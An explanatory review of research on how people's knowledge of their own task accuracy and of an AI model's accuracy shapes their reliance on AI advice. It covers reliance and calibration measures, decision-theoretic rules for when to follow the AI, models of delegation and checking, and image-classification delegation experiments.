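# Epistemic user uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions: how people's knowledge of their own task and of the AI model shapes reliance

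## The setting, the three kinds of knowledge and the measures

Epistemic user uncertainty is a person's incomplete knowledge of a task, of the AI model that helps with it, or of the data behind that model. It also includes not knowing how much one knows about each of these. The term is used in research on AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice, as in breast cancer screening or loan approval. Both the system and the person make mistakes. Someone who knew exactly when each was wrong would follow only the good recommendations, but people seldom know this.

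Researchers in this field distinguish reliance, the behaviour of acting on the AI's recommendation, from trust, an attitude towards the AI. The two often go together, but people can rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

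### The usual experiment

A participant reads a case, for example a hotel review that may be fake, and gives a first answer, often with a confidence rating. The participant then sees the AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and keeps or changes the first answer. This final answer is the one that counts. Because the researchers know the correct answer for every case, they can score the first answer, the recommendation and the final answer separately. The procedure comes from older research on advice between people, which calls the decision-maker the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor".

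*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) covers 22 studies of whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Twenty used this two-step procedure, and four, including some of those twenty, showed the recommendation together with the case. Without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the AI changed people's minds or only confirmed what they already thought. But asking for a first answer makes people work on the case before they see any advice, which many real systems do not do.

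The same review shows how much these experiments differ from professional work. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a working model. In most tasks, participants chose between fixed categories with one right answer, so the usual measures do not transfer easily to a chatbot's free text.

When people delegate, they hand over whole cases and the AI's answer is final, as in the experiment Fügener and colleagues published in 2021. They have to judge beforehand whether the AI will do better. When they receive a recommendation instead, they also learn whether the AI agrees with them, and they make the final decision in every case.

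### What the user may not know

Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI*, define epistemic user uncertainty as part of a scheme that sorts the uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions by its source. Data uncertainty comes from incomplete, outdated or inaccurate records. Model uncertainty exists even with perfect data, because a model only approximates the relation between its inputs and the outcome. Explanation-method uncertainty comes from the techniques used to explain a model's output, some of which contain random steps. The last source is the user, and it includes epistemic user uncertainty, attitudes to risk and ambiguity, personal traits such as AI literacy, and the mental processes people use to interpret uncertain information.

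The taxonomy is preliminary. The researchers presented it at the European Conference on Information Systems after three of five planned rounds of work. They had drawn on 143 papers and their own discussions, but still had to do a structured literature review and consult 12 outside experts.

The definition is also somewhat unclear about what users lack. It describes a partial lack of knowledge "about their metaknowledge of the task and AI model or the underlying data". Metaknowledge is knowledge about what one knows, so the literal meaning is that users do not know how much they know about the task, the model or the data. A looser reading is that they do not know enough about those things. The looser reading fits better with the paper's next sentence, which is about how users' knowledge varies with experience and domain expertise.

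The difference matters because a person can have one kind of knowledge without the other. A doctor who recognises 90% of melanomas but believes she recognises 70% knows the task well but underestimates her own ability, so she may defer to an AI that is less accurate than she is. A colleague who recognises 60% and is aware of this knows the task less well but has a sounder basis for deciding when to accept help.

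Most experiments study both forms of ignorance under names other than "epistemic user uncertainty", so the evidence is scattered across several literatures. In studies of "self-assessment", people estimate how many cases they got right. Studies of "mental models" examine what people believe about when an AI errs. Fügener and colleagues use "metaknowledge" for people's knowledge of their own abilities.

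Suppose that a doctor must decide whether a mole is a melanoma, and that an image classifier recommends "benign". What she knows falls under three headings:

- Task knowledge is whatever she knows that bears on the diagnosis itself. It includes her training and her private information, meaning facts that she has and the model lacks, such as the patient's remark that the mole doubled in size last month.
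- Model knowledge is what she knows about how accurate the classifier is and on which cases it errs. She may know that it is right in 90% of cases overall and still not know that it often fails on moles under hair.
- Data knowledge is what she knows about the images on which the developers trained the classifier and about the inputs that it receives for this patient. If she does not know that it receives only a photograph, she may assume that its verdict already takes the growth into account.

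Metaknowledge applies to all three kinds of knowledge. She may misjudge both how good her own diagnoses are and how well she understands the classifier.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more information could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Before the toss, someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the second.

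The source of a person's uncertainty matters when the person can postpone the decision or look something up. A doctor who is unsure because she has never seen the classifier's error record can ask for it, but she can't learn from any record how a disease with a partly random course will develop. If a person has to answer at once, the source may make no difference, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often make this argument.

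Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when a model receives one measurement but separate completely when it receives a second. Private information can act as that second measurement. For example, a photograph may leave a diagnosis open however good the classifier is, but the patient's history may settle it.

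The user's uncertainty is also distinct from the model's. A classifier can report 95% confidence while the person reading the figure doesn't know whether such figures are reliable. *Epistemic Misalignment in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes human from machine uncertainty and, within each, internal uncertainty from the uncertainty communicated. It argues that people read a chatbot's hedged phrases as degrees of belief, although training on human preferences has shaped the wording. If so, users can misjudge a model's accuracy even when it expresses doubt.

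Some designers want to tell users which kind of uncertainty a model has. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), on AI systems that prescribe drugs, proposes that a system should summarize the competing options when the case itself is ambiguous, and give no recommendation when the model was trained on too few similar cases. The proposal is a hypothesis about what clinicians will consider appropriate, and it assumes that a system can distinguish the two situations.

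Critics doubt that epistemic uncertainty can be cleanly separated from aleatoric uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, show that accepted definitions contradict one another even in a simple case. Suppose a model has narrowed the possibilities to two: an event is certain to happen, or it is certain not to happen. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum under definitions based on how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to zero under definitions based on how many remain. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite measurements in which these estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which means that they ordered the cases almost identically.

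Conversation makes the boundary between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty even less clear. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats uncertainty about a vague request as epistemic if the system could remove it by asking the user "Which economist?". If the system cannot ask, the same uncertainty is irreducible. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the boundary becomes subjective once a model can ask follow-up questions.

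Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. They instead define uncertainty in terms of a decision, as the loss that a person or model expects from the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower that loss. If every wrong answer has a loss of 1, someone who is 80% sure of an answer has an uncertainty of 0.20. If looking at earlier photographs would lower this to 0.05 on average, the reducible part is 0.15.

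These criticisms concern models, but they also apply to users. Calling a user's uncertainty reducible is not very informative unless we specify what information is missing and whether the user could get it before deciding.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest count compares the recommendation with the final answer, which gives four outcomes.

| | Final answer follows the AI | Final answer goes against the AI |
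|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| **AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

This count can mislead because people often agree with the AI without being influenced by it. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 cases in a yes-or-no task. A participant who ignores the AI makes the same mistake on 12 of them and never changes an answer. The participant's final answers match the wrong recommendation in 12 of 20 cases, which counts as an over-reliance rate of 60%.

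Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out the cases in which the first answer and the recommendation agree. They define two ratios over the remaining cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

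Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

If a person starts wrong on 20 cases where the AI is right and switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them, RAIR is 0.6. If the person starts right on 10 cases where the AI is wrong and stays with that answer in 7 of them, RSR is 0.7. The participant who never changes an answer has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and these two values describe the behaviour much better than "60% over-reliance".

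Researchers have not agreed on one measure of reliance. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simple count and ten used the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a scheme that labels every combination of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Two experiments can therefore produce different rates of over-reliance from identical behaviour.

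Schemmer and colleagues tried out their ratios in a 2023 study in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, an older type of text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that its advice was right on half of them. Participants who saw only the classifier's verdict had an average RAIR of 29.6% and an average RSR of 71.9%. This means they switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of disagreements when it was right and about 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was correct. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest otherwise.

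A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Their RAIR was 38.9%, a borderline significant difference from the first group's, and their RSR was 69.5%, which was not significantly different. They switched in about 39% of disagreements when the advice was right and 31% when it was wrong, so they distinguished right advice from wrong slightly better than the first group did.

An overall reliance score doesn't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong, because when an AI is right more often than not, people can improve their score just by agreeing with it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice that combined several types of input, written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when participants received one merged recommendation and by 3.8 points when they received it in separate parts. Yet participants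 overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the results gave no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish right from wrong advice.

Good ratios do not guarantee a good result either. Complementarity requires that the person and the AI together do better than either alone, and Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for this case. Their participants did not achieve complementarity. Final accuracy was 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them, and neither figure differed significantly from the accuracy of participants' first answers.

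### Measures of confidence

Reliance measures record what people did. Researchers assess what people knew about their own accuracy by comparing their confidence ratings with their results. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of right answers, so a person who is 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A negative value means underconfidence.

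Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a person gives half of their answers with 90% confidence and gets 80% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 70% right, their overconfidence is zero but their ECE is 0.10.

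Discrimination is the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If a person rates two right answers 90 and 60 and one wrong answer 70, one of the two right-wrong pairs is in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. A value of 1 means every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one.

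Three invented people who each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly show how far the measures can diverge.

| Person | Confidence ratings | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 50 answers (40 right), 60% on 50 answers (35 right) | 0 points | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| B | 75% on every answer | 0 points | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 60% on every right answer, 55% on every wrong one | −16 points | 0.44 | 1.00 |

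Person B is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 25 answers are wrong. Person C is badly underconfident, but could find every mistake by looking for the lower rating. C's ratings are far more useful for deciding which cases need the AI's help, provided that C or someone else knows how low a rating must be to warrant it.

The rating scale limits which measures a study can report. Schemmer and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers can use such ratings to measure discrimination, but to measure calibration they need probabilities they can compare with the share of right answers. The same measures work for model knowledge if participants estimate how likely the AI is to be right in each case.

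## When following the AI is the better choice

### The rule for a single case

Suppose that the doctor in the earlier example thinks the mole is a melanoma, although the classifier recommends "benign". In a yes-or-no case like this, exactly one of them is right. Let $p$ be the probability that the doctor is right about this mole before she sees the recommendation, and $q$ the probability that the classifier is right. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The classifier alone is right with probability $q(1-p)$, and the doctor alone is right with probability $p(1-q)$. When they disagree, the probability that the classifier is right is therefore

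$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+p(1-q)}$$

The classifier is right in more than half of disagreements exactly when $q$ is greater than $p$, so the doctor should follow it if it is more likely than she is to be right. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, the classifier is right in 0.24/0.38, or 63%, of disagreements. That is less than its usual 80% because the doctor's contrary opinion is evidence against it.

The rule treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. But if missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as removing a harmless mole, the doctor should remove the mole whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1 in 11. In the example that probability is 37%, so she should remove it even though the mole is more likely to be benign.

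Both $p$ and $q$ must be the probabilities for the case at hand. If the classifier is right on 90% of all moles but only 60% of those under hair, a doctor who is right on 75% of each kind should follow it for moles on bare skin and overrule it for moles under hair. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the same comparison for an ideal decision-maker, who chooses whichever answer has the higher expected payoff given the case, her own answer and the AI's recommendation.

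Their version does not require independent errors. If $a$ is the probability that both are right, the classifier alone is right with probability $q-a$ and the doctor alone with probability $p-a$, so the better choice still depends only on whether $q$ exceeds $p$. Correlation does change how much the two can gain from each other. Suppose that the doctor is right on 70% of moles and the classifier is right on all of those and on another 10%. The classifier is then right in every disagreement, so the doctor can never correct it. An answer on which they agree is right only 78% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

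### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, half are easy and half are hard. The person is right on 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, and the AI is right on 80% of each. Alone, the person is right on 70% of all cases and the AI on 80%. If their errors are independent within each half, the cases divide as follows.

| | Both right | Only the person right | Only the AI right | Both wrong |
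|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 easy cases** | 36 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| **50 hard cases** | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |

Someone who knows these accuracies and can recognise a hard case will keep their own answer on the easy half and follow the AI on the hard half. This gives 85%, which is better than either alone. Wrong beliefs remove the advantage:

| What the person believes | Easy half | Hard half | Final accuracy |
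|---|---|---|---|
| The true accuracies in each half | Own answer | AI's answer | 85% |
| "I am right on 85% of the hard cases" | Own answer | Own answer | 70% |
| "The AI is right on 95% of all cases" | AI's answer | AI's answer | 80% |

A wrong belief lowers the score only if it reverses the comparison between $p$ and $q$. A person who believes they are right on 75% of the hard cases overestimates themselves by 25 percentage points, but they still follow the AI there and score 85%. With another 10 points of overconfidence, they stop following it and score 70%. Likewise, believing that the AI is right on 85% of cases doesn't change the score, while believing that it is right on 95% lowers the score by 5 points. Someone who thought the AI was right on only 45% of cases would never follow it and would also score 70%. The effect of a given error depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

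Now suppose that a fifth of the hard cases depend on information only the person has, such as the patient's remark about the growing mole. On these 10 cases the person is right 90% of the time and the AI 40%. On the other 40 hard cases the person is right 40% of the time and the AI 90%. Their overall accuracy on the hard half is still 50% for the person and 80% for the AI. A person who doesn't know which cases depend on their own information can do no better than 85%. A person who does know can keep their own answers on those 10 cases and the easy half, follow the AI on the other 40, and score 90%.

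Even with complete accuracy figures for easy and hard cases, the person can therefore gain the last 5 points only by knowing that the AI never received the fact. Researchers have studied this situation by giving participants information and withholding it from the model.

### Why calibrated AI confidence may not be enough

Many systems display a confidence with each recommendation, which is apparently the value of $q$ for that case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a rational person may be unable to make the best decisions even when this confidence is perfectly calibrated.

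They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the AI each have some confidence that the answer is "yes". They argue that a rational person will decide monotonically, meaning that higher confidence on either side never turns a "yes" into a "no". For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident that treatment will help would also treat if both were 80% confident. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every monotone way of deciding falls short of the best one, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability.

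As a hypothetical example, suppose that both the doctor and the classifier tend to mistake a harmless kind of dark spot for melanoma. The four combinations below are equally common, and each cell gives the share of moles that are melanomas.

| | Classifier shows 40% | Classifier shows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor's suspicion low** | 10% | 80% |
| **Doctor's suspicion high** | 70% | 40% |

The classifier is calibrated, because 40% of the moles it rates at 40% are melanomas, as are 60% of those it rates at 60%. But these figures are averages over the doctor's two levels of suspicion, and they are wrong at each level. The best policy is to diagnose melanoma when either the doctor suspects it or the classifier's rating is 60%, but not both. This policy is right 75% of the time, but the doctor has no obvious reason to answer "benign" when she suspects melanoma and the rating is 60%. The best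 monotone policy is to answer "benign" only when she does not suspect melanoma and the rating is 40%, and it is right 70% of the time.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if the probability of "yes" never falls when one or both confidences rise. Some monotone policy is optimal if alignment is perfect, and otherwise the best monotone policy falls short of the optimum by an amount at most proportional to the size of the violations.

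Multicalibration is one way to achieve alignment. Here it means calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the invented case, the classifier would show 10% or 80% to a doctor with low suspicion, and 70% or 40% to a doctor with high suspicion. The doctor would have to state her suspicion before seeing the classifier's figure.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared this theory with data that Vodrahalli and colleagues published in 2022. The data covered 471 people who judged the period of paintings, sarcasm in online comments, the city in a photograph and whether a person's income was above $50,000. The "AI" confidence was a noisy average of human annotators' confidence. The score was AUROC, applied here to "yes" and "no" cases instead of right and wrong answers.

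People with AI advice outscored people without it in all four tasks, but they outscored the AI only on the cities task, which had the best alignment. On paintings, for example, they scored 82.0% and the AI scored 86.7%. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that alignment was the cause. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within one task.

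In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a study with 703 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. They gave a guess and a confidence rating before and after seeing the AI's probability that the card was red. These probabilities were calibrated by design. To vary how well they aligned with participants' own confidence, the researchers biased the selection of visible cards. In the worst-aligned group, the visible cards made the pile's share of red cards look closer to the AI's probability than it was.

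When people's first guess went against the pile's majority colour, the two better-aligned groups switched to it more often than the worst-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. The groups also saw different selections of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. The best score a monotone policy could reach barely differed between groups, so the loss described in the 2023 theorem can't explain the difference.

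A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its members saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with multicalibrated confidence figures from the AI. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and participants' final guesses matched the majority colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been good, but weak when it had been bad. The experiment therefore supports a small benefit from realigning an AI's confidence. Removing more of the violations might produce a larger benefit, but the experiment did not test this.

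Alignment may also make good decisions easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares learners by their regret, which is how far their decisions fall short of the best policy in total over $T$ cases. With $H$ levels of human confidence and $B$ levels of AI confidence, a learner without alignment may have to learn the right answer for every combination, and in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{HBT}$. With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for each level of their own confidence, and answers "yes" when the AI's confidence is above it. Regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{HT\log T}$, however many levels the AI uses. With four human levels and ten AI levels, the learner has four thresholds to learn instead of 40 combinations.

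The researchers tested this on the data from both earlier studies. Algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that did not, except on the income task, where alignment was poor. This test used algorithms rather than people, and they received the correct answer after every case. Real decisions don't always provide that feedback. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the customer would have repaid it.

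### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Someone who scores below the best possible result may be following the AI too often or too seldom overall, or following it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure these losses separately. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI, and then compare three scores:

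- $R$ is the best expected score for someone who uses all the available information.
- $R^m$ is the best expected score for someone restricted to the person's actual reliance level, who follows the AI in the cases where its advantage is greatest.
- $S$ is the person's actual score.

The total loss is then

$$R - S = (R - R^m) + (R^m - S)$$

Guo and colleagues call $R - R^m$ reliance loss and $R^m - S$ discrimination loss. "Discrimination" here means telling cases where the AI is the better choice from cases where the person is, not being more confident in one's own right answers than in one's wrong ones. They divide both losses by the largest gain the person and the AI together could make over the better of the two alone, so that results can be compared across tasks.

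In the first version of the worked example, $R$ is 85%. The person and the AI disagree on 38 of the 100 cases. The best policy is to follow the AI in the 25 hard ones, which gives a reliance level of 66%. The losses below are in percentage points, before the division.

| Behaviour | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 80% | 5 | 0 |
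| Never follows the AI | 0% | 70% | 15 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in 25 disagreements chosen at random | 66% | 77% | 0 | 8 |

Advising the person who follows the AI at random to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help, because they already rely on it the right amount. They need to learn which cases are hard.

The example also shows why a good decision can still lead to a wrong final answer. A person who makes the best use of what they know still follows the AI in five cases where it is wrong and rejects it in four where it is right. This gives them a RAIR of 0.83 and an RSR of 0.64, using the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. To score 1 on both, they would have to know which answer was right in every disagreement.

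Guo and colleagues applied their method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was best, but this lowered their score only slightly. Most of their loss was discrimination loss. People working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone, but far below the best possible score.

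The method produces part of that gap. The main analysis treats almost every observation as unique, so the ideal decision-maker effectively knows which answer is right whenever the person and the AI disagree. In the worked example, this would raise $R$ from 85% to 94% and count the extra 9 points as room for improvement, although nobody could have foreseen those outcomes. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which lowers the estimate of $R$, and reported that their conclusions held.

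On some tasks, even perfect judgement about when to follow the AI would hardly improve on following it every time. This was the case in a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, where the AI was much better than the participants. On such tasks, a failure to achieve complementarity is weak evidence of how well people judged the advice.

### The cost of checking

In the cases so far, the person chose between two finished answers. At work, people often give a task to an AI and then decide how carefully to check the result. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe this decision about checking, but neither research team tested its conclusions on people.

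In *Delegation and Verification under AI* by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), a worker either does a task or delegates it to an AI, and chooses how much effort to spend on checking. The worker succeeds alone with probability $p_w$ and the AI with probability $p_a$. Checking finds a fraction $\phi$ of the AI's errors, and the worker then redoes those tasks. The probability that a delegated task succeeds is

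$$p_a + (1-p_a)\,\phi\,p_w$$

The model assumes that workers find more errors when they put more effort into checking, but with diminishing returns. It also assumes that checking never spoils a correct result, and that a worker who redoes a task is as likely to succeed as on any other. In the main setting, the worker's accuracy alone ($p_w$) is 0.75 and the AI's ($p_a$) is 0.65, so a worker must find at least 38% of the AI's errors for delegation to be as accurate as working alone.

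A worker weighs success against effort and chooses to work alone, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. A small change in ability can switch a worker from one of these to another. Even a worker who knows exactly how accurate the AI is may delegate without checking to an AI less accurate than they are, because the extra successes from doing the task themselves aren't worth the effort to them. So a lack of checking doesn't prove that a worker misjudges the AI. Employers usually lose more from a failure than workers do, so they may be worse off when workers delegate this way.

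Misjudging the AI's accuracy adds to the problem. Huang and colleagues compare workers who believe the AI is right 70% or 60% of the time when the true figure is 65%. Those who overestimate its accuracy delegate more to it, and more of them do worse than they would without AI. Those who underestimate its accuracy work alone more often, which avoids some harmful delegation but also misses some gains.

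A five-point error in a worker's belief about the AI's accuracy can matter if she is nearly indifferent between working alone and delegating. In the main setting, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 and a checking ability of 0.3 on the model's scales works alone if her belief is correct, and succeeds 75% of the time. If she believes that the AI is right 70% of the time, she delegates, checks just enough to find 24% of its errors, and succeeds 71% of the time.

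Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from records of a clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts' labels on 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using AI. The AI alone matched them on 36.8%. From these figures, they infer that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. They describe this as an illustration, not a validation of the model.

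Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study a worker with a fixed number of hours who uses AI on every project. Each project takes a set-up time $t_0$ and a review time $t$, and the worker chooses $t$. The AI succeeds with probability $q$, and if it fails, the worker corrects the result with probability $1-e^{-t}$. Over $C$ hours, the expected number of successful projects is

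$$\frac{C}{t+t_0}\left(1-(1-q)e^{-t}\right)$$

Longer reviews make each project more likely to succeed but leave time for fewer projects. The worker knows the AI system's size but may misjudge how much that size improves results on this kind of work. The table applies the model to 100 hours of work with a set-up time of one hour.

| AI's true success rate | Worker's belief | Review time per project | Successful projects |
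|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.15 hours | 32 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.60 hours | 38 |
| 30% | 0% | 1.15 hours | 36 |
| 18% | 32% | 0.55 hours | 34 |
| 30% | 50% | None | 30 |

A worker who thinks the 30% AI is useless spends too long reviewing but still does better than without it. A worker who believes it succeeds half the time stops reviewing and does worse than without AI. The last two rows illustrate the paradox in the title. Both workers overestimate the effect of the AI's size equally, but the one with the better AI completes fewer successful projects because the drop in reviewing outweighs the improvement in the AI. Qi and Wang prove that this can happen whenever the overestimate is large enough. When workers underestimate the effect, a better AI never reduces output, but the gains are smaller than they could be.

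Underestimating the AI has different effects in the two models because the worker has different options. Huang and colleagues allow the worker to refuse the AI, so a worker who underestimates it may not use it at all. In Qi and Wang's model the worker always uses the AI, so one who underestimates it reviews too much. In both models, people are as good at correcting the AI's failures as they are at other cases. If the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for the worker, checking will correct fewer of them than either model predicts.

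## What people know about their own accuracy

People need metaknowledge, an awareness of what they do and don't know, to judge whether they or the AI are more likely to be right. Without it, they can make poor use of an AI even when they are willing to accept its help.

### Delegation in both directions

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared people who could hand cases to an AI with an AI that could hand cases to people. The first experiment took place in August 2018. The task was to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. For each photograph, participants chose one of ten categories, each illustrated with 13 example pictures.

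The AI was Inception v3, an image-recognition network. It gives each category a score that researchers can read as the probability that the category is correct. It classified 77 of the 100 images correctly, and the average score of its chosen answers was 0.769, so on average its scores closely matched its accuracy.

Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them extra for each correct answer. One group classified every image alone. A second group could delegate any image to the AI. They knew its overall accuracy but never saw its answers. A third group also classified every image alone, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. The researchers used the person's answer if the AI's score for an image was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the AI's answer otherwise.

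| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI delegates to people | 87.0% |

People who could delegate images to the AI did not score significantly higher than people who could not, and they would have scored higher if they had delegated every image. Delegating images to people raised the AI's score by 10 points, and only three of the 146 combinations of AI and person scored below the AI alone.

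People had more room than the AI to improve by delegating, but they gained less. For 89.9% of the answers, the person, the AI or both were right, so perfect delegation would have added about 18 percentage points to people's accuracy and 13 to the AI's. People gained about 2 points, while the AI gained 10.

A person who always knew whether their own answer was right could have reached 89.9% without knowing anything about the AI. They would classify every image they could get right and delegate the rest, which could not lower their score however bad the AI was. Delegation is therefore a fairly direct test of metaknowledge, though a person who is only 60% sure of an answer also needs to know whether the AI is more than 60% likely to be right on that image.

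The AI delegated well because its scores were lower on the images it was likely to get wrong. This remained true when the researchers repeated the experiment in January 2021 with blurrier images. On these, the AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people averaged 48%. When the AI delegated every image with a score below 0.5, combined accuracy was about 63%.

### Why people delegated the wrong images

One possible explanation for the poor results is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms, especially after seeing them make mistakes. Another is that people wanted help but didn't know when they needed it. To distinguish these explanations, Fügener and colleagues first looked at which images people delegated.

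Of the 100 images, 59 were relatively easy, meaning that at least 70% of people working alone had classified them correctly. Within this group, people delegated harder images more often. The fitted rate rose from about 2% for images that everyone recognised to 18% for images that 70% recognised. On the other 41 images, the delegation rate stayed between 17% and 19%, whether most people or almost nobody could classify them.

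In a second experiment, 453 people also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image with a certainty rating of 1 to 3, and for the last group the software delegated those images automatically.

| | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
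| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Algorithm aversion does not fit these results. People who learned the rule delegated more than twice as many images as people who chose freely, and in every group people delegated more when they felt less certain. Enforcing the rule removed any effect of reluctance, but accuracy still did not differ significantly from that of the AI alone, even though a similar rule had raised the AI's own accuracy by 10 points.

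The researchers concluded that the problem lay in people's certainty ratings. Average certainty rose with accuracy on the easier images but not on the harder ones. Among the harder images, people were about as certain about those that few could classify correctly as about those that more than half could classify correctly.

This failure is narrower than the phrase "lack of metaknowledge" suggests. When people in the free-choice group answered themselves, they were right 43% of the time at certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. Their ratings distinguished right from wrong answers overall, but were little help in telling the hard images apart.

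Some of the shortfall also came from the AI's mistakes. The accuracies in the first experiment imply that the AI was right on only about 64% of the images that people got wrong. Someone who delegated an image they rated 3, on which their own answer had a 68% chance of being right, may have gained nothing. Participants knew the AI's average accuracy but couldn't judge its accuracy on a particular image. Ratings under the enforced rule were unusually high, so some people may also have overstated their certainty to keep control of an image.

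Feedback didn't help in a February 2021 experiment, in which the researchers showed one group their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer after each image. This group scored 54.4% and delegated 12.4% of images, while the group without feedback scored 53.4% and delegated 12.0%. But both groups scored far below the 2018 participants, which the researchers attribute to careless work on the platform during the pandemic, so the result is weak evidence about what attentive people could learn from feedback.

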